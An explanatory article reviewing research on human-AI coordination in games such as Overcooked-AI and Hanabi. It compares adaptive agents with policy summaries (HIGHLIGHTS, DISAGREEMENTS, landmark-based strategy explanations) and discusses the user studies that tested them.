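# Explaining a trained agent's coordination strategy so that people can understand and change it

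## Why a trained partner needs explaining

A joint task is a task whose result depends on the actions of two or more partners, such as two people carrying a sofa down a staircase, or a warehouse worker and the robot that brings the boxes. A machine partner needs a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation. An engineer can write the policy by hand, or the machine (the agent) can learn it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned the reward. The result is typically a neural network that produces competent behaviour, but nobody can read the policy from its many thousands of numerical weights.

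A trained agent picks up coordination habits as it learns its task. For example, it may fill one pot and ignore the other, walk around the table in only one direction, or hand things over in one place or not at all. Nobody wrote these habits down, and the person working with the agent sees only its movements. Research on explaining such agents starts from this problem. Researchers disagree about whether explanation is the right solution, and many would rather build agents that adapt to the person.

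Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked-AI, a two-player cooking game simplified from a commercial video game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving window. Each soup earns the team 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. The recipe is trivial, but the game is difficult because the designers drew floor plans in which the cooks block each other or have to divide the work. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), over 700 papers use the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

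The simplest way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which the partner is a copy of the agent. Write $S(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average score when one cook follows policy $\pi_1$ and the other follows $\pi_2$. Self-play searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $S(\pi, \pi)$. The method has produced champions at Go and StarCraft, but Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show why that success may not carry over to games with a shared reward. In the competitive game, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that needs the partner's help, but the partner chooses differently and both get 1, the worst result available.

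Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a wider range of partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) first train a set of self-play agents and keep copies of each from earlier in its training, which serve as less skilled partners. They then train a new agent to maximise the mean of $S(\pi, \pi_p)$ over all partners $\pi_p$ in this collection. Agents trained this way scored higher with people than both self-play agents and agents trained with an imitation of human play, and people preferred them as partners.

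### Two habits that work, and fail together

A coordination strategy is a team's stable pattern of who does what, where and in which order. It is coarser than a policy, which covers every situation one agent may meet. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, define a strategy in much the same way and compute it from both players' actions, since neither player's actions determine it alone. Many policies can carry out the same strategy. For example, two pairs of cooks share a strategy if all four cooks fetch their own onions and walk clockwise, even if one of them takes longer at the pot. One policy can also take part in several strategies if it responds differently to different partners.

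Suppose two cooks work in a narrow corridor that runs in a ring around a counter. They score 100 points if both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise, and nothing if they walk in opposite directions, because they block each other. Neither direction is better, so self-play settles on whichever one happened to be rewarded during early random moves. The training score is 100 either way, so it doesn't show that an agent would fail with a partner who walks the other way. If two agents from separate training runs are paired, and each is equally likely to have learned either direction, their expected score is 50, because their directions match only half the time.

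Trained agents do split like this. Zhang and colleagues compared the eight self-play agents in a population by placing each in identical situations. In a layout called Coordination Ring, which has such a corridor, some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner went up, which starts a clockwise round, and others went right, which starts a counterclockwise one. Carroll and colleagues had already seen how this affects people in the same layout. Their self-play agents could handle only one direction for any given part of the job, while people had no fixed preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way. The problem is most extreme in the card game Hanabi. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams that mixed learning agents from independent training runs scored barely more than zero.

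In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a robot and a person are making a sandwich. Each assumes the other is getting the bread, so each makes the reasonable choice to fetch the condiments.

### The frozen cook

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) document a mismatch of this kind between a person and an agent in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They played Coordination Ring with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had made public. The person sensibly planned to pass ingredients across the central counter so that neither cook would have to walk the ring, and started the game by setting an ingredient on the counter. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining episode, then put an onion in the pot, and the team finished with 0 points.

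The person also tried the agent's strategy, which had become clear only through repeated games with it. Both cooks moved clockwise, each fetching ingredients and carrying them to the pots alone. This earned 40 points, from two soups worth 20 points each.

The agent had trained with a partner that imitated recordings of human players, rather than in self-play. In the original study by Carroll and colleagues, 60 people each played all five layouts with a single agent, and agents of this type performed best, earning significantly more than self-play agents and agents trained in an evolving population. Carroll and colleagues also remark that in Coordination Ring this type tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. So an agent that could adapt to a person's route still had no useful response to an ingredient on the counter. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the recordings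 did not contain the passing strategy.

The case is a demonstration, not an experiment, and it does not include the score that two willing partners would get by passing items over the counter in that layout. Without that score, it is plausible but not shown that the person's plan is better.

Another kitchen, Optional Collaboration, allows a comparison of that kind. The cooks have onions and tomatoes, and a soup that mixes them is worth more than a soup of one ingredient, but mixing takes time because the cooks must pass ingredients across a counter. Paleja and colleagues wrote two fixed strategies by hand and ran them. Cooks who worked separately and served single-ingredient soups scored 306, while cooks who shared ingredients scored 408, a third more. Because both strategies were written by hand, these scores show what is possible in the kitchen but not what training produces.

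The trained agents did worse. A fictitious co-play agent averaged 295 points with the simulated partner from its training, close to the score for working separately, and the people who played with it did not score much higher. Roughly a third of the partners in fictitious co-play behave at random, and Paleja and colleagues conjecture that an agent trained with them has to learn to do the whole job itself. If they are right, the training that makes the agent a tolerable partner for strangers also keeps it from sharing the work. The person would have trouble noticing this, because 295 points looks like the score of a team that is doing fine.

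### Good scores and unhappy partners

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. Together they build five coloured piles in ascending order, for at most 25 points. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. A hint usually has to convey more than its literal content, which works only if both players interpret it the same way.

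*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) paired 29 adults with two partners: SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules, and Other-Play, a trained agent. Other-Play was a strong candidate for playing with people because its training method aims to prevent private conventions. In published results, an earlier self-play agent scored 24.0 with a copy of itself but 3.0 with agents from other training runs, while Other-Play scored 24.1 and 22.5. Each participant played three games with one partner and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order and did not tell participants which partner was which. Participants filled in a questionnaire after every game and compared the two partners at the end.

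The scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.709), but participants favoured SmartBot on every comparison question except the one about mental workload. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it understood them. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three favoured SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of the three had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the 10 novices did, though the groups rated SmartBot about the same. The partners tied on workload, but comments suggested that Other-Play often felt undemanding because people had given up on working with it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

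A larger follow-up found no consistent preference for partners whose rules a person could in principle write down. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two partners from a pool of eight. This time SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings for teamwork, and some trained agents were among the best liked. Those agents were trained with off-belief learning, a method that in its basic version produces agents that act only on the facts of the game, without conventions about what a partner's moves imply. The team's score was again only weakly correlated with how much people liked a partner (0.20, excluding a partner that played at random).

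Visible blunders seemed to matter a lot. Excluding the random partner, each extra percentage point in how often a partner discarded a card known to be playable was associated with a drop of about 9 points on a 35-point teamwork scale. Participants could also click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43% of the clicks made after a partner played a card were for a card already known to be unplayable. Some odd-looking moves may be good because of consequences too far ahead for a person to foresee. For those, the 2025 study proposes that developers either train the agent not to make them or tell the person about them beforehand and explain the reasoning. The two Hanabi experiments show that people mind a partner they can't understand, but neither tested whether an explanation beforehand would change that.

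### What the person is missing

A mental model is a person's working idea of how the agent behaves and what it will do next. People form one even without help. In a layout called Cramped Room, the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues always carried soup to the serving window by the same path, even when the person was standing in the way, and players worked this out and learned to keep clear. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of games to the second, which the researchers interpreted as the person adapting. But learning by trial and error is slow and covers only the situations that happen to come up.

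Situation awareness is a person's understanding of the current situation, whereas a mental model is knowledge they carry from one situation to the next. Human-factors researchers divide situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

In the kitchen, perception means noticing that the agent is standing at the counter with empty hands and that the pot holds two onions. That is enough to avoid walking into the agent. Comprehension means understanding how those facts bear on the task. The agent may be standing still because it is waiting for soup, or because the situation is unlike anything in its training. These look identical on the screen, but the person should wait in the first case and change plans in the second. Projection means predicting that the agent is about to bring the third onion, so that the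 person can fetch a dish instead of bringing a fourth. Dividing work during the task depends mostly on projection, because a partner who waits to see what the agent does will always react late.

Overcooked-AI shows both players everything, so the person facing the frozen cook could perceive the whole game but could not tell why the agent had stopped or what would get it moving. Paleja and colleagues argue that unreadable policies hinder both mental models and situation awareness. They point to earlier work in which showing people a partner's policy as a decision tree improved their awareness of what the partner was doing.

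### Making the agent adapt instead

None of this would matter much if the agent could recognise what its partner was doing and adapt to it. The person could then cook however they liked, without having to read an explanation beforehand or remember it. That is an advantage in a fast game, where attending to an explanation distracts from cooking.

Zhao and colleagues built an agent of this type from recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI. They reduced each recording to its sequence of larger steps, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, grouped similar sequences into strategies, and trained one policy for each group. During a game, the agent checks which policy best predicts the person's recent moves and gives that policy more weight in choosing its next action. In a study with 125 people, compared with a non-adaptive agent, it improved team performance in two of five kitchens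 and ratings of how smoothly the team worked in three.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, called TALENTS, which needs no human recordings. Its designers start with 500 to 700 games between simulated cooks with varied habits. They train a neural network to compress 50 time steps of one cook's play into eight numbers, so that a second network can predict the cook's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current scene. Cooks with similar habits end up with similar numbers. A standard clustering method then sorts these sets of numbers into groups, and each group counts as one strategy. The method found eleven strategies in an open-plan kitchen.

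The designers then train the agent. In every practice game, they pick a cluster, and the second network plays the partner in that cluster's style. The agent receives the cluster's identity, which makes each of its possible actions more or less likely, so it learns a separate response to each style.

With a new partner nobody can supply the identity of the cluster, and the agent has to infer it while playing. It keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of the $K$ clusters, all equal at the start. At every time step each cluster yields a probability for the action that the partner actually took, and the cluster's loss $\ell_c$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a bad prediction costs a lot. The weights then change in two stages:

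$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first stage shifts weight towards the clusters that predicted well, at a speed set by $\eta$. The second takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total and spreads it evenly. The agent then plays its response to the cluster with the most weight.

If two clusters have equal weights, and one gave the partner's action a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.4, a single update with the study's values ($\eta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$) moves the weights from 50:50 to about 52:48. The game runs at ten steps a second, so these small changes add up quickly. The even spreading is there to let the agent revise its estimate of the partner's strategy. With eleven clusters, no weight falls below 0.4/11, or about 3.6%, so a strategy that looked wrong for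 two minutes can still gain the highest weight within moments if the partner switches to it. The designers tested this by replacing the simulated partner halfway through a game. A version without the spreading stage failed to adjust to the new partner and lost points in the second half.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens. They played one game with TALENTS, one with an agent trained on a wide range of generated partners but without the clusters, and one with an agent trained directly against the simulated population. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated TALENTS above the directly trained agent for trust and for how fluently the team worked.

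Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. They had 73 people play short games with each of six agents in Coordination Ring and another layout. Their agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. Another 25-person study, in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), suggests why variety helps in Coordination Ring. When the right move depended on which convention the players were following, the convention that ordinary self-play had found was the best match for people's play only half the time.

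The case for adaptation is therefore good. All of these results come from trained agents playing with real people, and they show gains in team score, which is stronger evidence than many studies of explanation have.

### Outside the repertoire

An adaptive agent can adapt only to kinds of behaviour it has met before. The designers of TALENTS say it generalises to new partners only when they behave much like those in its training data, and Zhang and colleagues say the diversity of the training population limits their agent. When a partner's strategy is new, TALENTS settles on the nearest cluster and plays the response to that cluster. The mathematics behind the weights guarantees that the agent's total loss stays close to that of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, as long as the partner does not switch too often. But this loss measures errors in predicting the partner, so if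 every cluster fits poorly, the guarantee still holds even though the pair may fail to make the soup.

People fairly often have reasonable preferences that an agent's training partners lacked. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup. Agents trained for score cook onions, including every partner in a fictitious co-play population built from them. When a person who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes, the fictitious co-play agent ruins their plan. More partners trained the same way would not have helped, because cooking onions is the best way to score. Someone has to anticipate a preference for tomatoes, and the person in the kitchen can't tell whether anyone did.

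Even an agent that adapts to its partner may need explaining, because it responds to what the person does, and what the person does depends on what they believe the agent can do. Suppose an adaptive agent in Optional Collaboration has learned both to cook alone, which scores 306 points, and to share ingredients, which scores 408. A person who thinks the agent only works alone will cook alone. The agent will correctly infer this and do the same, and the two can continue that way indefinitely, scoring about a hundred points less than they could. Telling the person about ingredient sharing, in a single sentence, would be enough to change this. No experiment seems to have tested exactly this situation, but it follows from how the agent's inference works.

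Most work on adaptation fits the agent to the person without considering that the person is also watching the agent and adjusting to it. *NestRL* (2026) makes this criticism of its own field and trains agents with partners that themselves adapt. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works on human-AI collaboration in general, found that neither side adapted in 23, only the AI adapted in 8, only the person adapted in 12, and both adapted in 7. People evidently do a large share of the adapting already, and an explanation gives them better information for it than a series of collisions does.

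Explanation alone can only help so much. In the frozen cook example, knowing the agent's habit raised the team's score from 0 to 40 and no further. The person understood the partner but gave up the plan to pass items over the counter, which would have worked only if somebody had changed the agent's policy. Paleja and colleagues drew the same conclusion and went on to test with 50 people whether users could edit a partner's policy themselves. People need to know what a policy does now to change it sensibly, so they need explanation even where it gains little on its own.

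The two remedies can be combined. An agent like TALENTS already stores a list of strategies and a running estimate of which one its partner is following, which is close to an explanation. A designer could show that estimate on the screen, but the strategies are unnamed clusters of points in an eight-dimensional space. Before people could use the display, someone would have to work out that cluster 7, for example, is a cook who brings onions but never washes plates.

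## Finding an agent's strategies and showing them before the task

The usual way to show people an agent's strategies is a policy summary, a short description or selection of examples meant to convey how the agent behaves overall.

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, distinguish a summary of an agent's strategy from an explanation of a single decision after the fact. For example, a summary shows a doctor, before any patient arrives, what a system would prescribe in a range of cases. They name collaboration as one use for summaries and propose testing them by measuring how well a person works with an agent after studying its summary. In the experiments that established the technique, participants answered an easier question, usually which of two agents was better.

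### Picking the moments that matter

Most of what an agent does is dull, so a summary needs a rule for choosing moments. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, took theirs from the agent's Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

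$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose a cook stands at a finished soup with a dish in hand and estimates 60 points for pouring the soup and 40 for walking off. The importance is the difference, 20. In the middle of an empty floor, the cook might estimate 51 points for one direction and 50 for each of the others, so the importance is 1.

The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent in simulation and keeps the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states. A second version compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, to avoid filling it with near-duplicates.

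Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had learned Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people because the best agent took risks early, which made them think it would soon die. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped further with the hardest comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a user study.

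Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look at the policy itself. Their policies give each action a probability, and a critical state is one in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions. They measure this with entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s),$$

which is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and rises as its choice becomes more random. With two actions the maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (nats are the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The critical states are those with entropy below a threshold $t$:

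$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \{\, s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) < t \,\}.$$

This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice makes no difference. Ordinary training can produce an agent that is certain of its action in every state, so every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that the agent becomes decisive only where the choice affects the outcome. Even then, they found it more reliable to identify critical states by how far the best Q-value in a state exceeds the average.

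In one study, researchers showed 60 people two learned drivers of similar overall safety, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. Some people saw ten critical states per driver, others saw a one-minute recording, and others saw random states. Only the people who saw critical states said they would take control significantly more often from the driver that failed in those situations.

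People judged these summaries by what they contained and were poor at noticing what was missing. In a separate experiment with the game Pong, Huang and colleagues gave 72 people either a success rate or handmade sets of critical states. Seeing the agent do the wrong thing lowered people's trust significantly, but seeing a set that lacked an important situation did not. Amir and Amir similarly found that people's confidence often did not match their accuracy. So if a summary leaves out a whole way of doing the task, people will probably not notice.

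### What a summary of one agent leaves out

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance scores tend to pick out extreme behaviour, where the agent risks doing very badly. This is useful to someone supervising a self-driving car, but someone sharing a kitchen with an agent more often needs to know about the agent's choices that are safe but have to match their own.

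In the ring-shaped corridor, two cooks have to walk the same way round. An agent that learned to walk clockwise with a copy of itself will have a high Q-value for clockwise and a low one for counterclockwise. HIGHLIGHTS may well select the junction where the agent chooses a direction and show it setting off clockwise, which is useful. But the clip doesn't show that counterclockwise would have worked equally well with a partner who also went that way. The score is based on one agent's estimates, which reflect the habits of the partner it trained with.

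Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that separate summaries of two good agents can look alike even if the agents differ everywhere else, because both may rate the same situations as most important and act identically in them. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, it lets the second agent play for a few steps, records the result and returns to the point where they differed. Viewers see both continuations on one screen. In a study with 74 people and the game Frogger, viewers identified the better agent significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries, in all three pairings. A second study, in which 45 people judged driving styles, had more mixed results.

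Two agents usually disagree far too often for a person to review every case, so the program ranks the disagreements. It takes the situation in which each agent's continuation ends, adds up both agents' valuations of it, and compares the two totals. A large gap means that the disagreement mattered. Amitai and Amir give overtaking on the left or on the right as a disagreement that may not affect the outcome, and they are right to drop it for someone choosing between two drivers. But a partner about to enter the ring has to know whether the direction will be clockwise or counterclockwise, and the ranking would put that disagreement near the bottom because both directions end equally well.

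Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* that earlier policy summaries dealt with agents working alone. They set out to summarise what a whole team does under each of its possible strategies, and to show this to the person before the game.

### From recorded games to a list of strategies

The main test task is a maze for two players. Each player has to fetch one jewel and carry it to an exit, but each jewel lies behind a door that stays open only while someone stands on a button elsewhere. The players therefore take turns holding doors open for each other. They can do this in four ways, depending on who fetches which jewel and in what order.

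The method starts by collecting recordings of all the players together (joint runs), each with a list of numbers (a strategy vector) that describes how the team played. In the maze, these runs came from *Co-GAIL* (Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2021), a model trained on recordings of pairs of people. One network takes a strategy code of two numbers between −1 and 1 and produces both players' actions. Another network has to recover the code from recent play, which pushes different codes towards visibly different behaviour. During a real game, this second network estimates the person's strategy and the robot responds to it.

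This kind of imitation easily loses rare strategies, because a model can do well by copying the common ones. Wang and colleagues added a training term that penalises the model if it can't reproduce a recorded human action from the code it has inferred. When two of the four maze strategies each made up only about 17% of the recordings, Co-GAIL still produced all four, while the comparison methods produced fewer examples of the rare ones or none. This matters for explanation because a strategy missing from the codes can't appear in any later step.

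Pandya and colleagues generated the runs for their second task with a numerical solver rather than by learning. In this task, three agents must cross a shared space to separate goals without colliding. The solver computes plans for all three that form a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by slightly changing only its own plan. The researchers ran the solver 500 times from slightly different starting positions and kept the resulting plans as strategy vectors.

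The next step is to sort the vectors into groups with k-means clustering. The algorithm places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Somebody has to supply $k$, and here the researchers used silhouette analysis. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

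$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 if the point sits firmly in its group and negative if it would fit better in another. The usual practice is to try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest average.

For example, four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11 have an average silhouette of 0.90 when grouped into two clusters, {0, 1} and {10, 11}. Splitting the second pair gives three clusters and an average of 0.45, because a point alone in its cluster counts as 0 by convention. Two clusters is therefore the better choice for these points. In the navigation task, the analysis gave three clusters.

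The silhouette measures how well separated the clusters are numerically, so even well-separated clusters may not look like different plans to people. People would clearly see different plans in the maze, where the clusters differ in who holds which door. They might not in a kitchen, if two clusters differed only in how fast the cooks walk.

### Landmarks

Each cluster needs a description short enough for people to study before a game. Pandya and colleagues build this description from landmark states, which are situations that every run of a given strategy passes through.

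The idea of landmarks comes from automated planning, and *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) adapted it to policies that act under uncertainty. The paper's example is an assistant that plans a trip to the airport, with alternatives for traffic and delays. The full policy is a graph with many branches, but all of them may pass through the same station, then the airport shuttle stop, the airport and gate 10. These shared points are landmarks, and listing them in order gives a usable summary. Some landmarks follow from the task, since a traveller has to get to the plane to board it. Others depend on the policy, so being in a taxi is a landmark if this policy always uses one, even though other policies could manage without.

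Landmarks can make the summary of a policy much shorter. In one set of benchmark problems, policies could reach 3,973 situations on average but had about six landmarks, while the task itself had no landmarks. People also seem to find landmarks a natural way to summarise a policy. Sreedharan and colleagues asked participants to summarise a policy by picking four facts out of 13. Of the 164 choices made by the 41 people who passed the comprehension questions, 76% were landmarks, compared with the 38% to 46% expected from random picking.

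Sreedharan and colleagues compute landmarks from a complete description of the task and the policy, so they can prove that every run passes through them. Pandya and colleagues have only recordings of runs. They divide the space of situations into cells and look for cells, or groups of cells, that all the recorded runs of one strategy share. This works with any agent that can be recorded, but it can't prove that every run passes through the landmarks. If ten recorded runs pass the same corner, the corner becomes a landmark, though an eleventh run might avoid it.

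The designer also chooses the number of landmarks. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that if a policy does nearly the same thing every time, nearly every state it visits is a landmark, and the summary becomes as long as the run. Pandya and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of landmarks for each strategy in advance.

### Where the strategies part

The first landmark matters most to a partner because it should show the team at the point where the strategies diverge. Pandya and colleagues find that point by modifying Huang and colleagues' concept of critical states. They look for states in which the policy prefers different actions under different strategies, which they call strategy-critical states.

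Write $\pi(\cdot|s,z_i)$ for the probabilities of the team's actions in state $s$ under strategy $z_i$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ is from another set $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is 0 if the two are identical and grows as $Q$ becomes a worse guide to actions drawn from $P$. With $k$ strategies, the strategy-critical states are those where the average over all ordered pairs exceeds a threshold:

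$$\mathcal{SC}_\pi = \Big\{\, s \;\Big|\; \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,z_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s,z_j)\big) > t \,\Big\}.$$

Suppose there are two strategies and two actions, clockwise and counterclockwise. At a junction in the ring, strategy 1 chooses them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and strategy 2 with (0.1, 0.9). The divergence of strategy 1 from strategy 2 is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}.$$

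The divergence in the other direction is the same, and each strategy's divergence from itself is 0. The average over the four ordered pairs is $(0 + 1.76 + 1.76 + 0)/4 \approx 0.88$ nats.

Now take a state where both strategies act with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), such as beside a finished soup, which any sensible cook would pick up. All four divergences are 0, so their average is too. The entropy is about 0.33 nats, the same as under either strategy at the junction, so Huang's definition treats the two states alike. But a partner could guess that the agent will pick up the soup, and would need to be told what it will do at the junction.

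The entropy test can mislead even more if someone applies it to the agent's overall behaviour. When the two strategies are equally common, the probabilities at the junction average out to (0.5, 0.5). The entropy is then 0.69 nats, the highest possible with two actions, so the choice at the junction appears not to matter.

The new definition also avoids the problem with ranking disagreements by their outcome. It doesn't use reward estimates, so a choice between two equally good directions keeps its full score. But the policies must be slightly random, because the divergence becomes infinite if one strategy never takes an action that another sometimes takes.

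When Pandya and colleagues applied it, most of the strategy-critical states showed the two players just before they committed to a particular strategy. The researchers used these states to set the first landmark of each explanation.

### Putting the landmarks into words

Many participants in early trials wanted text with the pictures. The researchers wrote out the rules of each game and translated every landmark into plain sentences by hand, giving the row and column of each player, door and button. They then gave ChatGPT two consecutive landmarks and asked it to describe, in fewer than 15 words, what had happened between them.

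In their example, the person (H) starts near a button and the robot (R) starts lower down in the maze. In the next landmark, H is standing on the button and R is at the door with a jewel. ChatGPT wrote that H moves up to the button and that "R moves up and right to collect Upper jewel". This description is correct and easy to read, but it omits the dependence that makes this a joint plan, which is that R can get through the door only while H stays on the button. The participants knew the rules and could work that out, but in a less familiar task, this might be the information people need most.

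The language model also receives only the two snapshots, so any account it gives of the path between them is a guess. In a small maze, there are few wrong guesses it could make. Pandya and colleagues suggest that a model able to read images could replace the translation by hand, which would remove most of the labour but add another possible source of error.

### The experiment

Pandya and colleagues recruited 49 people, aged 18 to 70, to play both games in person with a video-game controller. After dropping data affected by technical errors they had 43 participants for each task, in four groups:

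- One group saw landmark images with text.
- Another saw landmark videos, in which a recording of the strategy froze for ten seconds at each landmark while the text appeared.
- A third saw the plain recording.
- The last got no explanation.

The groups were small, from 7 to 14 people per task.

Each participant first played one game, either after an explanation of one strategy or with no explanation. The robot then guided the participant through the remaining strategies in random order, with an explanation before each game. Finally, everyone played with a new robot partner that followed a randomly chosen strategy without announcing it.

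| Measure | Maze | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the first game | Both landmark groups faster than no explanation; plain video not significantly faster | All three explanation groups faster than no explanation |
| Rated fluency of the first game | No significant difference | All three explanation groups higher than no explanation |
| Following the suggested strategy | Landmark images above plain video | No significant difference |
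| Number of strategies tried | Both landmark groups above no explanation; plain video not significantly | All three explanation groups above no explanation |
| Speed with a new partner | No significant difference (p = 0.79) | No significant difference (p = 0.29) |

Explaining the strategy beforehand sped up the first game in both tasks, which is the clearest result. Pandya and colleagues think that landmarks made less difference in navigation because each agent only has to avoid the others. In the maze, a player who goes to the wrong place leaves the other waiting at a closed door.

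The evidence that landmarks are better than video is weaker. In the maze, the landmark groups beat the group with no explanation and the video group did not, but this doesn't show that the landmark groups beat the video group. The only significant advantage over plain video was that people shown landmark images followed the robot's suggestion more often. Those images came with text and the plain video didn't, so the landmarks may have helped, or adding a sentence to the video about who should stand on which button might have worked as well.

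A higher count of strategies tried also partly reflects people doing what the robot proposed. Before each game, the robot suggested a different strategy to the people who got explanations, but it suggested nothing to the others, who tended to repeat whatever had happened in the first game. Trying more strategies is still useful if people would otherwise settle into the first one they happen to find.

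The explanations showed no benefit with the new partner. By then everyone had practised the same task several times from the same starting position, and Pandya and colleagues suggest that this practice had taught the groups without explanations as much as they needed. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers removed outliers from each measure, and the reported statistics imply that the comparison for the first navigation game used 34 of the 43 participants.

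### The robot that people actually played with

Although the explanations in the maze described strategies that a model had learned from people, that model did not control the robot. Pandya and colleagues had intended it to, but it proved too brittle in an early trial, where it finished the game with only 25% of participants under one of the four strategies.

Wang and colleagues had reported success rates of 80% to 100% in this maze, but with four users, each of whom played 20 games with the agent. Pandya and colleagues suspect that those users had learned how to handle it. This fits another result from the original study, in which Co-GAIL succeeded only 53% of the time when it played with recordings of people, which couldn't react to it. Much of its success with live users may have come from the users adapting to the agent.

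For the main experiment, the researchers therefore built a planner for each strategy that moves the robot from its current landmark to the next. The robot also used the person's first moves to estimate which strategy's opening landmark they were heading for, and then followed that strategy, so a participant who ignored the explanation still got a cooperative partner. In the navigation task, the other agents followed the solver's plans without trying to infer what the person was doing.

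So no learned policy controlled a robot in either task. In the maze, the explanation was therefore bound to be accurate, because the planner had to move through the same landmarks that people had seen. With the learned policy, people could have studied a correct description of a strategy and then watched the robot fail to carry it out three times out of four. That might be worse than no explanation, since a person who trusts the description will stand on the button and wait.

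The experiment is good evidence that people do better at the start with a reliable partner if they have seen its strategy first. It doesn't show whether landmarks taken from a trained agent's recordings describe what the agent will do with an unfamiliar partner. Anyone who wants to use the method on such an agent should first test each strategy with a variety of partners, then either fix the strategies that fail or tell people about them. This test would be fairly straightforward for TALENTS, which already has the strategy clusters and thousands of recorded steps.

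### How long a briefing helps

A larger experiment with a different kind of briefing found a similar pattern over time. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people fly a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside an agent that flew a second aircraft by following hand-written rules. The team earned points for identifying targets and for identifying the weapons of hostile ones, which carried some risk. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work. A third of the participants read a six-page document about the agent beforehand, a third flew a practice round with it, and a third got only the basic commands.

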